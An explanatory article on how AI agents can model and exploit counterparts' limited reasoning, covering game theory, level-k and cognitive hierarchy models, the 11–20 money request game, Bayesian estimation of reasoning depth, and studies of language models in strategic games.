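# How AI agents model and exploit the limited reasoning of their counterparts

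## What it means to exploit a counterpart's limited reasoning

Game theory studies situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what the others choose, such as a chess match, an auction or a wage negotiation. Its classical results concern players who reason about one another without limit. Real people, however, think only a step or two into what others will do, plan over short stretches and fall into habits, and computer programs have predictable patterns of their own. An agent that can model such limits in its counterpart, meaning the person or agent on the other side of the game, negotiation or trade, can often earn more than it would against an equal. Computer poker researchers have worked on this for decades, and it now matters more widely because AI agents have begun to bargain on people's behalf. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an office market in which the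 company's AI models haggled for its employees, people with the stronger of two models got better prices, and those with the weaker one did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game has two or more players, a set of strategies for each player to choose from, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that represents how much the player values the outcome. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what it believes the others will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

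The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* introduces these ideas with two hunters who have lost sight of each other. Together they can catch a stag, worth 2 to each. Either can catch a hare alone, which is worth 1, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare gets 0. Each hunter's best response is to go for whichever animal they expect the other to go for, so both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which to choose, so what a hunter should do depends on a prediction about the other. In other games, no combination of fixed choices is stable, and the players have to randomise. A strategy that assigns probabilities to actions is called a mixed strategy, and John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium when players may use mixed strategies.

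The stag hunt rewards coordination. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. Most real-life interactions fall between these extremes. They are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) cites a catalogue of games with two players and two actions each. The catalogue distinguishes games only by how the players rank the outcomes, which gives 144 games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, since two of them can usually gain by combining against the third.

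An equilibrium strategy is safe in a two-player zero-sum game because it guarantees a minimum average payoff whatever the counterpart does. In a mixed-motive game, it may guarantee very little. In the stag hunt, for example, hunting the stag is part of an equilibrium, but it earns nothing if the other player hunts hares.

### Rock-paper-scissors against a player who likes rock

Exploitation means using a model of the counterpart's predictable errors to score higher than equilibrium play would. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, let a win score 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time, and a player who does so averages 0 against anyone. But if the counterpart plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, a player who always chooses paper averages 0.25 per round.

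| Exploiter's move | Against rock (1/2) | Against paper (1/4) | Against scissors (1/4) | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

Paper is the best response, and always playing it gains an average of 0.25 per round, while equilibrium play gains nothing on average. Against a counterpart who plays only rock, the example in *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024), the gain rises to 1 per round.

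But a player who always chooses paper is very predictable too. If the counterpart notices and switches to scissors, the exploiter loses 1 a round, so 25 such rounds erase the gains of the previous hundred. Exploiting less often leaves the ratio of gain to risk at one to four. For example, an exploiter who plays paper in a fifth of the rounds and the equilibrium mix in the rest gains 0.05 a round and risks losing 0.2.

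*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) measures this exposure by a strategy's exploitability, a standard measure of the extra payoff, above the equilibrium value, that an opponent could obtain by countering the strategy optimally. The player who favours rock has an exploitability of 0.25. The one who always answers with paper has an exploitability of 1, four times as high. Caen and colleagues trained an agent to model and exploit opponents in Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards, and compared its winnings with those of equilibrium play on the same deals. The agent gained 0.821 big blinds a hand (the big blind is a standard betting unit) against a player who raised wildly, but its average gain over twelve flawed opponents was only 0.106. Trying to exploit small errors could leave the agent worse off than equilibrium play, as it did by 0.171 big blinds a hand against a player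 who called somewhat too often.

An agent usually estimates probabilities such as the half and two quarters by counting the opponent's past moves. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent who has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds. The natural estimate is that the opponent plays each move with those frequencies, and the natural reply is to play scissors more often. But counting can miss patterns in the order of moves. A player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors in strict order has the same totals as an equilibrium player, yet anyone who tracks which move follows which can beat that player every time.

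The detail in an agent's model of its counterpart therefore limits what the agent can exploit. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared people with large language models in 300-round games against scripted opponents. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did. The researchers then searched for short programs that reproduced each group's choices. The program that fitted the human players tracked only how often the opponent made each move, while the programs that fitted the stronger AI models tracked moves in the context of earlier ones. The researchers present these programs as hypotheses about behaviour, not as descriptions of the actual mechanism. Even the stronger models did no better than chance against the most complex scripted opponent.

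### Three limits that an agent can exploit

Playing rock too often in rock-paper-scissors is a crude error. In more complicated games, the important limits are in how a counterpart reasons about others, how far ahead it plans, and how it learns.

A counterpart may reason only a few steps about other players. Some players choose without considering what anyone else will do. Others assume that everyone else does this and best-respond to it, and others go one step further. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes Nash equilibrium as the limit of this process at infinite depth. A counterpart who stops after a few steps can be far from equilibrium, and an agent that identifies where the counterpart stops can best-respond. In the rock-paper-scissors example, paper beats a player who favours rock without thinking, and scissors beats a player who expects rock and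 so plays paper.

**A short planning horizon.** A player's planning horizon is the number of future rounds it considers when choosing a move. Kroer and Sandholm (2019), in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, model a player who looks a fixed number of moves ahead, estimates the value of each position at that depth, and aims for the best one. An opponent with full foresight can steer such a player towards positions that look good at the horizon but turn out badly later. In two recreational games, however, the short-sighted player often did as well as it could have with full foresight, provided its estimates matched the positions' values in an equilibrium. Kroer and Sandholm also prove that even correct estimates are not always enough to match full foresight. An exploiter has to know how its counterpart values positions, and if it is wrong, the counterpart may be able to exploit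 it.

A counterpart who adapts can still be exploited if the way it adapts is predictable. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) analyses a buyer whose algorithm is mean-based, meaning that it rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is well behind another's. In the early rounds, the seller lets the buyer have the item for nothing, so bidding high builds up a large total payoff. The seller then overcharges, and the buyer keeps bidding high at a loss because the total for that action is still ahead. With a suitable schedule of such offers, the seller can collect nearly all of what the goods are worth to the buyer. This can happen even when the buyer's algorithm guarantees that, in the long run, it does about as well on average as the best single fixed action would have done.

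### One trade, and four ways to come out ahead

In bargaining, a reservation price is the worst price at which a buyer or seller would still trade. The surplus is the total gain from a trade, which equals the gap between the two reservation prices. If a buyer would pay at most $100 for a used bicycle and its owner would take no less than $60, the surplus is $40. At a price of $80, each side gains $20; at $92, the seller gains $32 and the buyer $8. The sale is a mixed-motive game because neither side gets any of the $40 if the talks fail, but setting the price is a zero-sum contest over how to divide it.

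Such games can have many equilibria, so "more than equilibrium play would earn" is a less definite standard here than in rock-paper-scissors. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of AI buyers and sellers, uses the even split as its reference point and measures the seller's advantage as the seller's gain minus the buyer's. At a price of $92, that advantage is $24.

Suppose a buyer opens at $60 and always agrees to meet the seller halfway. A seller who doesn't know this asks $100, and they settle at $80. A seller who has noticed the habit asks $124, and they settle at $92. The second seller is exploiting the buyer, because the extra $12 comes from a model of how the buyer behaves and would disappear if the buyer bargained differently.

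An agent with better private information can gain an advantage even if its counterpart makes no reasoning errors. A seller who had learned that the buyer would pay at most $100, and who could make a credible final offer, would ask for $99. Even a buyer who reasoned flawlessly would do better to accept than to walk away, because the seller's advantage comes from knowing the buyer's valuation.

Greater general skill does not require a model of the counterpart either. The clearest example is Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess (a variant in which players see only part of the board) at a superhuman level. According to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), its designers deliberately had it play near equilibrium without modelling its opponent. In one position, its best move is a gamble that wins at least half the time against anyone.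 A quiet endgame would probably be better against a weak player, but Obscuro cannot tell which players are weak. It still beats people because in chess, unlike rock-paper-scissors, a bad move puts the player who makes it at a disadvantage even when the opponent makes no special effort to punish it.

A better result for the stronger party does not establish exploitation. In Project Deal, the stronger model may simply have made better offers. The same difficulty arises in human bargaining. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) summarises a study by Backus and colleagues (2020) of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, which found that experienced players captured more of the surplus and that patient buyers paid less. The experienced players may have read people better, but they may equally have known more about prices. Separating these explanations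 would require changing the counterpart's habits, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the stronger party's behaviour changed in response.

Exploitation is also distinct from lying, as the seller might do by inventing a rival buyer who has offered $95. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents that negotiate over staffing, treats lying as asserting a falsehood and deception as the broader attempt to make someone believe one. By this definition, misdirection is deception even though it uses only true statements. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) likewise adopts a definition under which any action can deceive, including a strategic omission. Always playing paper deceives nobody. The $124 ask is a less clear case, because it asserts nothing false but may lead the buyer to overestimate how much the owner values the bicycle. Exploitation and deception can therefore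 overlap, but neither implies the other.

*Fig* (2026), which examines the behaviour of AI agents in games, uses "exploitation" in a different sense, to mean profiting from a loophole or from a mismatch between the stated rules and the enforced ones. The seller who asks $124 is exploiting a weakness in the buyer's habit, not a loophole in the rules of haggling.

### The same prediction between partners

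Predicting a counterpart is not inherently hostile. Wang and colleagues observe that the ability they measured could make AI models better partners for people, but could also let them outmanoeuvre people in negotiations. The outcome depends largely on the game.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied cooperation with a game in which two AI agents repeatedly choose between two options and score only if they choose differently. They varied the depth of mentalising, which is how many layers of "what they think I think" an agent's model of its counterpart contains. Pairs whose depths differed by exactly one layer earned all 75 available points, while every other pairing averaged between 0 and 22. Two agents that each expect the other to act without reflection will adjust in the same way and choose the same option. Mu and colleagues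 then built an agent that estimates its partner's depth from past rounds and adjusts to it, and it coordinated well with different kinds of partner. The estimate raises both agents' scores in this game, whereas in a zero-sum game it would let an exploiter win.

But predicting a partner's actions does not always help. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, had pairs of AI agents do household chores in a simulated home. When they required each agent to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own, the success rate fell in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information. Seeing what the partner was currently doing reduced wasted effort for every model. The predictions were often poor, and even with complete knowledge of the house, the two weaker models named the wrong type of next action more than half the time. Mu and colleagues'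 agents could score only by anticipating each other's choice, but the household agents usually had useful work to do whatever their partners did next, so a bad prediction could only get in the way.

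## Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models of shallow reasoning

In Mu and colleagues' coordination game, two agents did well together only when one reasoned exactly one layer deeper than the other. Economists had already seen how much such differences matter among people. When people first play an unfamiliar game, their choices often differ from the Nash equilibrium in a regular way, as if they had thought only one or two steps ahead about what the others would do. Two related models describe this pattern. In the level-k model, which Dale Stahl, Paul Wilson and Rosemarie Nagel introduced in the mid-1990s, a level-0 player does not reason about others, and a player at any higher level best-responds to the belief that everyone else reasons exactly one step less. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player instead believes that the others are spread over all the lower levels. *Structural Models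 of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) reports that such models often predict people's first choices better than equilibrium does.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

The standard illustration is a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Economists also call it the beauty contest, because in 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers tried to guess which faces other readers would find prettiest.

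If level-0 players choose at random, their guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects that average and guesses two-thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3 and so guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. In general, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches 0 as k grows. Zero is also the only equilibrium. If everybody guessed the same higher number, anyone could win outright by guessing slightly lower.

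*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) reports that real groups typically average between 20 and 35. If the average is 33, the winning number is 22. A level-2 guess is almost exactly right, and a player who worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would be further off than someone who guessed 40. When the same group plays several times, its average moves close to 0, so the levels mainly describe how people play in first encounters.

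### A population of mixed depths

A level-k player's picture of the others is odd, because it contains only one kind of person. Camerer and colleagues replaced it with a mixture. In their model, the share of players who use k steps of thinking follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

Here τ is the average number of steps in the population, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). Camerer and colleagues chose this formula because each further step strains working memory more. The number of k-step players is τ/k times the number of players one step below them, so the numbers fall quickly at deeper levels.

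A player who uses k steps has an accurate idea of the relative numbers of people who think less, but does not realise that anyone thinks as much or more. The share that this player assigns to h-step players is:

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)] if h is less than k, and 0 otherwise.

With τ = 1.5, for example, a two-step player believes that 40% of the others choose at random and 60% think one step. In the guessing game, this player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7, whereas a level-2 player would guess 22.2. The same calculation gives the guesses of players who think more steps, assuming the group is so large that one guess hardly moves the average.

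| Steps of thinking | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| Very many | almost none | 0 | 22.3 |

The two models differ most in their predictions for players who reason many steps deep. In the level-k model, each extra step takes a player's beliefs further from the real population, and the guess falls toward 0. In the cognitive hierarchy model, extra steps bring the player's beliefs closer to the true mixture, in which most people stop early. The guesses settle at 22.3, which is the winning number because it is two-thirds of this population's average guess of 33.5.

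Camerer and colleagues estimated τ in 60 games and found a median of 1.55, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.98 and 2.21. They suggest 1.5 as a default for predicting play in new games. Their model also accounts for why players reach one equilibrium rather than another. Suppose a share of the stag in a stag hunt is worth 2 and a hare 0.7, and the hunt succeeds only if everyone joins. A one-step player in a pair expects the other to join half the time, so hunting the stag is worth 1 on average, more than the hare. In a group of three, the player expects both others to join only a quarter of the time, so hunting the stag is worth 0.5 and the player chooses the hare. Players who think further make the same choices. Both outcomes are equilibria at any group size, but in experiments larger groups end up with the worse one more often.

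There is also some direct evidence that people expect others to reason at a mixture of levels. In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017) had some participants play games and others predict the players' choices. The predictors often expected a few naive players and others who best-respond to them.

### What each depth earns in the 11–20 game

Depth of reasoning is hard to measure with the guessing game, because players can approach it in several ways and a small change in their expectations changes their best guess. Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a simpler game in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other also receives a bonus of 20 shekels.

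Someone who ignores the other player will ask for 20, so that request is a natural level 0. A level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on. No pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium, because at least one player could always gain by changing theirs. In the symmetric equilibrium, players randomize over requests from 15 to 20, and each of these requests earns 20 shekels on average.

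Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students who had not studied game theory, and published how often each request was made. A request's average payoff against a randomly chosen student is the request itself plus 20 times the share of students who asked for one shekel more. Since 30% of the students asked for 18, a request of 17 would earn an average of 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23.

| Request | Level | Students who chose it | Equilibrium share | Average payoff against the students |
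|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 5% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 10% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 15% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 20% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 6% | 25% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 1% | 25% | 16.2 |
| 14 | 6 | 6% | 0% | 14.2 |
| 13 | 7 | 3% | 0% | 14.2 |
| 12 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 12.6 |
| 11 | 9 | 4% | 0% | 11.0 |

A player who used the equilibrium mixture against these students would average 20.33 shekels, the same as the students averaged against one another. Always asking for 17 would average 23, or 13% more, while reasoning all the way down to 11 would earn little more than half as much as the equilibrium mixture. The most profitable depth is therefore one step above the counterpart's, and each step beyond that reduces earnings. In a mixed group, the best depth is one step above a level at which many players stop. Asking for 16 undercuts the most popular request, 17, but asking for 17 earns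 slightly more because almost as many students asked for 18 and the player gives up one shekel less.

The cognitive hierarchy model leads to the same request. Arad and Rubinstein estimated that their students thought an average of 2.36 steps ahead, and in the fitted model everyone who thinks three or more steps ahead asks for 17.

This exploits the counterpart but takes nothing from them, because the experimenter pays the bonus. It is also fragile, because if all the students learned to ask for 17, a request of 17 would earn only 17, while a request of 16 would earn 36.

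### Players who make mistakes

Both models assume that a player who has formed a belief then picks the best action without fail. A noisy version relaxes this by making better actions only more likely. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, use such a version to simulate opponents. A level-k opponent plays action s with a probability proportional to

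exp(λ × [u(s) − u_min] / [u_max − u_min])

where u(s) is the payoff of the action if the other player is at level k−1, and u_max and u_min are the highest and lowest possible payoffs. The number λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the opponent chooses at random, and as λ grows its choices approach an exact best response.

In the 11–20 game, a level-2 player expects a request of 19 and should answer with 18. By this formula, the player does so about 20% of the time at λ = 1, 57% at λ = 3 and almost always at λ = 10. An exploiter who has correctly identified the level and asks for 17 would average 21.1, 28.4 and 36.9 shekels respectively. Anyone can get 20 shekels for certain by requesting 20, so knowing how deeply a careless counterpart thinks may be worth very little.

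Adding noise requires an extra parameter, and Camerer and colleagues found that it generally improved the fit only a little in the games they studied. Noise mattered more in the 11–20 game, where Arad and Rubinstein had to treat about a third of the choices as random when they fitted a model with levels 0 to 3.

### How deep people go

In the 11–20 game, 74% of the students chose 17, 18 or 19, which correspond to one to three steps of reasoning. Arad and Rubinstein also asked them to explain their choices in writing. Nearly all of those who chose 18 or 19, and 77% of those who chose 17, described step-by-step reasoning. Those who chose lower numbers often said they guessed. Only one student described four steps and nobody described more, so the 4% who chose 11 almost certainly did not reason through nine steps.

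Players may stop because each further step in this game gives up another guaranteed shekel. Arad and Rubinstein tested this with a version in which every request below 20 guaranteed the same 17 shekels, and the students still did not go deeper. Arad and Rubinstein conclude that people stop because they do not believe others will go beyond two steps. They connect this with the trouble most people have following a sentence that nests four layers of one person's thoughts about another's.

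Other groups reason to different depths. In the guessing games that Camerer and colleagues collected, the estimated average was 1.0 steps for chief executives, 1.1 for 80-year-olds, 1.6 for American high-school students, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. Some of these samples were small (20 executives and 26 portfolio managers), but the differences are large enough that an exploiter who assumed 1.5 steps for everyone would sometimes be badly wrong.

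### Where language models fall

Language models can carry level-k reasoning much further than people do. Zhang and Sarkar described an opponent's level to four recent models and checked whether each model played exactly one level higher, at depths from 1 to 10. To make published solutions harder to recall, they altered the payoffs of familiar games and built a new game in which five players sit in a ring and earn bonuses for particular gaps between their number and their neighbours'. The correct answers in the ring game run 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12 and so on, so a model cannot find them by subtracting the same amount each time.

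Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the model and the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54% of trials, but it was within one level of the right action at least 91% of the time. Its individual best responses were correct, but it typically stopped one step short. None of the four models showed a limit similar to the human one of about three steps.

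A model's unprompted play differs from what it can do when told its opponent's level. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* tested six sizes of an older model, Qwen 2.5, without telling it the opponent's level. In the guessing game, guesses mostly fell as model size increased, which suggests more steps of reasoning, although two of the six sizes broke the pattern. Each size kept returning to one or two numbers, while people's guesses spread over several levels. Making a model's output more random spread its guesses around its most common number but did not reproduce the human mix of levels.

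The word "static" in the title refers to what happened in repeated play. In a ten-round game, players chose how much to put into a common fund. Each contribution benefited everyone but returned less to the contributor than it cost. People cut their contributions by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose slightly, and the largest model almost always contributed its usual amount even when the instructions marked the final round. The paper's interpretation is that a model retrieves a level of reasoning that fits the type of game and then keeps it, without revising its beliefs about the other players. This may not hold for stronger systems, since the same paper cites a 2026 benchmark of 25 models, many of them more capable, in which cooperation collapsed in the last round.

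There is some evidence, most of it indirect, that an AI agent that reasons deeply may overestimate the people it plays against. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* cites a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which frontier models guessed about 18 in the guessing game, while people guessed about 37. If people average 37, the winning number is 24.7, so a guess of 18 is too low. It would be right for a group that averaged 27. In other guessing games, according to a 2024 study that Zhang and Sarkar cite, models trained to reason had an estimated reasoning depth of about three, compared with less than two for people. But a low guess shows that a model overestimated people only if it expected to play against people. A model that expected to play against copies of itself could reasonably guess lower.

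Zhang and Sarkar also found a failure that looks like overestimation but has a different cause. When the models saw only past moves by a level-0 opponent, the correct reply was a single best response, but they went several steps further, even though their written reasoning had correctly identified the opponent's behaviour. Both failures hurt an exploiter in the same way, because a reply that is three steps too deep can earn less than one made with no strategic thinking.

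### How far a measured level can be trusted

Every level in these models depends on level 0, which researchers have considerable freedom to choose. For instance, the largest Qwen model guessed 44.4 in the guessing game at every setting. No number of steps from a level-0 guess of 50 produces 44.4, but if level 0 guesses 100, level 1 guesses 66.7 and level 2 guesses 44.4, so the model looks like a level-2 player. Arad and Rubinstein describe a similar problem with a hide-and-seek game. One team of economists assumed a particular level 0 and inferred many players at levels 3 and 4. Another researcher examined the players' own arguments and found that the players had no common starting point and that few had gone beyond two steps. The 11–20 game largely avoids this problem because 19 is the best response both to a player who asks for 20 and to one who chooses at random.

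A player's choice can also match a level whose reasoning the player didn't use, or match no level at all. In a game where two players divide a pool of items and get nothing if their demands overlap, a level-1 player asks for whatever the level-0 player leaves, and a level-2 player asks for the same items as the level-0 player. Zhang and Sarkar point out that level-0 and level-2 players therefore can't be distinguished by their demands. In three of the games that Camerer and colleagues analysed, the model failed badly because many people chose an equilibrium strategy that no number of reasoning steps would have reached.

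Another objection is that a person's level can change with the situation. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) models players as if they take another step of reasoning as long as its value is at least as great as the mental effort. They then choose an action according to how deeply the opponent seems to think. Someone capable of four steps who expects a level-1 opponent will play at level 2, so the observed level may understate the person's ability.

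Alaoui and Penta tested this with 120 students in Barcelona, using a variant of the 11–20 game. When they raised the bonus from 20 tokens to 80 (from 1 euro to 4), the students requested fewer tokens, as they would if they had thought further. Students also played at deeper levels against opponents they considered more sophisticated, such as science students rather than humanities students. But a bigger bonus also makes it worth giving up more guaranteed tokens for the same chance of winning, so an unsure player might ask for less without having reasoned any further. Either way, a level that an agent measures at low stakes may be too low when the stakes rise, and people who know they are playing a powerful AI may not play as they would against a friend.

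Even a small change in the rules can change which depth of reasoning earns the most. Arad and Rubinstein gave 72 other students a version of their game in which a request of 20 also won the bonus if the other player asked for 11. The equilibrium stayed the same, but 47% of the students now asked for 19 and only 10% for 17. The best request against this group is 18, which earns 27.4 shekels on average. An exploiter who had learned from the first group to ask for 17 would earn 21.4.

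The most damaging evidence concerns predictions about individuals. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2014), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, had the same people play four undercutting games, broadly similar to the 11–20 game, and six two-player guessing games. They estimated one level for each person in each family of games. The two estimates agreed for 27.3% of people, slightly below the 29.4% expected by chance. If Ann had a higher level than Bob in one family, she was no more likely than Bob to have the higher level in the other. Quizzes measuring general intelligence, memory and the ability to read emotions from people's eyes mostly did not predict levels either.

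Part of the instability may come from the experiment itself. Georganas and colleagues gave shorter instructions than an earlier study of the guessing games and did not test whether participants understood how to best-respond. When they applied their method to that study's data, a person's level in one guessing game matched their level in another 41.9% of the time, compared with 34.7% in their own guessing games. Levels matched most often in the undercutting games, at 57.6% compared with 26.3% expected by chance. The average depth of a population may therefore be a usable first guess in an unfamiliar game, as Camerer and colleagues propose, but an estimate of one person's level is much less useful outside the kind of game that produced it.

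## Inferring how deeply a counterpart thinks and plans

To exploit a counterpart's depth of reasoning, an agent has to estimate it from how the counterpart plays the current game, because depth measured in one kind of game does little to predict depth in another.

The usual method is Bayesian inference. The agent starts with a probability for each level, called the prior. After each action, it works out how likely a player at each level would have been to choose that action, and shifts probability towards the levels that made the action likely. If p(k) is the probability of level k before the counterpart takes action a, the probability afterwards is

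p(k | a) = p(k) × P(a | k) / [sum over all levels j of p(j) × P(a | j)]

The likelihood P(a | k) has to allow for mistakes. Otherwise, a single mistake by the counterpart would permanently rule out its true level.

### Three rounds of updating

Suppose an agent plays the 11–20 game repeatedly against a counterpart whose level is fixed somewhere between 0 and 3. The agent can use Camerer and colleagues' typical population, which averages 1.5 steps of thinking, as its prior, restricted to those four levels. It can calculate the likelihoods using the noisy best-response formula with precision λ = 3. Level 0 picks each of the ten numbers equally often, and level 1 expects a request of 20. The counterpart asks for 18, then 17, then 18 again.

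| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of asking for 18 | 10% | 6.1% | 57.0% | 6.3% |
| Chance of asking for 17 | 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 56.1% |
| Belief at the start | 24% | 36% | 27% | 13% |
| Belief after 18 | 12% | 11% | 74% | 4% |
| Belief after 18, 17 | 14% | 7% | 50% | 28% |
| Belief after 18, 17, 18 | 4% | 1% | 89% | 5% |

In the first round, level 2 starts with a probability of 0.27 and has a 0.57 chance of asking for 18, which multiply to 0.153. The products for all four levels add up to 0.207, so the new probability of level 2 is 0.153/0.207, or 74%. The second request, for 17, is more typical of level 3, but level 2 remains more probable because of the first request. The third request leaves little doubt about the level.

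The agent bases its best reply on the probabilities of all the levels, including the less likely ones. Before it sees any evidence, its best request is 18, with an expected payoff of 23.2 shekels. After the first round, its best request is 17, with an expected payoff of 25.8. That payoff drops to 23.5 after the confusing second round and rises to 27.3 after the third.

How fast the agent learns depends on how careful the counterpart is, as measured by λ. If λ = 3 and the counterpart requests 18, that single request favours level 2 over level 1 by about nine to one. The ratio is only two to one at λ = 1, and about 1,800 to one at λ = 10. The agent usually has to estimate λ too, and if it assumes too high a value, it will read a careless slip as strong evidence of a different level.

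### Depths that look alike

More rounds do not help distinguish two levels that choose the same action, as levels 0 and 2 do in the item-division game that Zhang and Sarkar analyse. Suppose the pool is three books and two hats, and both players value every item. If a level-0 player asks for two books and a hat, level 1 asks for the remaining book and hat, and level 2 again asks for two books and a hat. If levels 0 and 2 also make the same mistakes, their likelihoods are equal in every round, so the ratio between their probabilities never changes. With the prior used above, level 2 would still be about 1.1 times as probable as level 0 after a thousand rounds.

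Zhang and Sarkar turn this into a condition that a game must meet to measure depth. Let a(0) be the level-0 action and let a(k) be the best response to a(k−1). The game distinguishes levels up to K only if a(0), a(1), …, a(K) are all different. With a limited number of actions, the sequence must eventually repeat. The 11–20 game has ten possible requests, so it can separate at most ten levels. A level-9 player asks for 11, which nobody can undercut, so a level-10 player asks for 20, as level 0 does.

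Confusing two levels that choose the same action doesn't hurt the exploiting agent on the current move, because the best reply to both is the same. It does hurt when the agent has to predict how the counterpart will react to something new. If the agent starts to demand more, a level-2 player who notices may adjust, while a level-0 player will carry on as before.

### Language models that see only past actions

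Zhang and Sarkar tested language models in four games, all of which meet their condition for opponents at levels 0 to 9. In some trials, they described the opponent's level to the model. In others, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past actions, and its instructions didn't mention levels or opponents who reason about others. The table gives the range across the four models when the past actions contained little noise (λ = 10).

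| Game | Opponent described | 30 past actions | 30 past actions, within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 game, altered | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% | 81–90.5% |
| All-pay auction | 54–92.5% | 10–18% | 77.5–89.5% |
| Demand game | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.5–6% |
| Five-player ring | 41–87% | 55–66% | 56–71% |

In the auction, each player bids from 0 to 10, both pay their bids, and the higher bidder wins 12. In the demand game, each player asks for a share of 20. If the demands are too large together, the player who asked for less receives 80% of their demand and the other receives nothing.

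An opponent's past actions can be easier to use than a description of the opponent. In the 11–20 game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 81% of the time with past actions and 49% with a description, probably because with past actions it didn't have to count the steps. A player who can see that the opponent usually asks for 60 doesn't need to know which level that is.

Part of the collapse in the auction and the demand game may come from the scoring. Zhang and Sarkar counted a reply as correct if it was the best response to an opponent who never makes mistakes, but their formula produced opponents who sometimes do. In the demand game, a level-1 opponent generated this way asks for 19 only 41% of the time and otherwise almost always asks for less. The most profitable reply to this mix of demands is 15, which earns about 10.5 on average, while 18, the reply counted as correct, earns 5.9. In the auction,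 the best bid against an opponent who makes mistakes is usually one higher than the "correct" bid, which would explain why so many of the models' bids were off by exactly one level.

The finding that models reason several steps past an opponent who does not reason at all needs the same caution. Zhang and Sarkar described a level-0 opponent as always taking one particular action, but its past actions were random. In the auction, the best bid against a random bidder is 10, which earns 1.45 on average, but the scoring treats it as ten steps deep. The bid of 1, which the scoring counts as correct, earns 0.64 on average. Results for a level-9 opponent have a similar problem. In the altered 11–20 game, requests run from 50 to 70 and undercutting by exactly 2 earns a bonus of 24. The scoring called for a request of 50, but the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials, as if they had ignored the opponent.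 Asking for 70 was in fact the better choice, because the opponent asked for 52 only about 76% of the time, which made a request of 50 worth 68.3 on average, less than the certain 70.

The accuracies therefore can't distinguish a model that misread its opponent from one that found a more profitable reply than the one being scored. Average earnings would better measure skill at exploitation. Accuracy was higher when a model wrote that the opponent was reasoning about its choice. Sonnet 4.6 was right in 40% of such trials and 19% of the rest, and the other three models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. This may only mean that the easier trials prompted such remarks.

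### Beliefs about beliefs

In a repeated game, an agent's action also affects what the counterpart believes and does in later rounds. The agent has to consider how far ahead the counterpart plans as well as how deeply it reasons.

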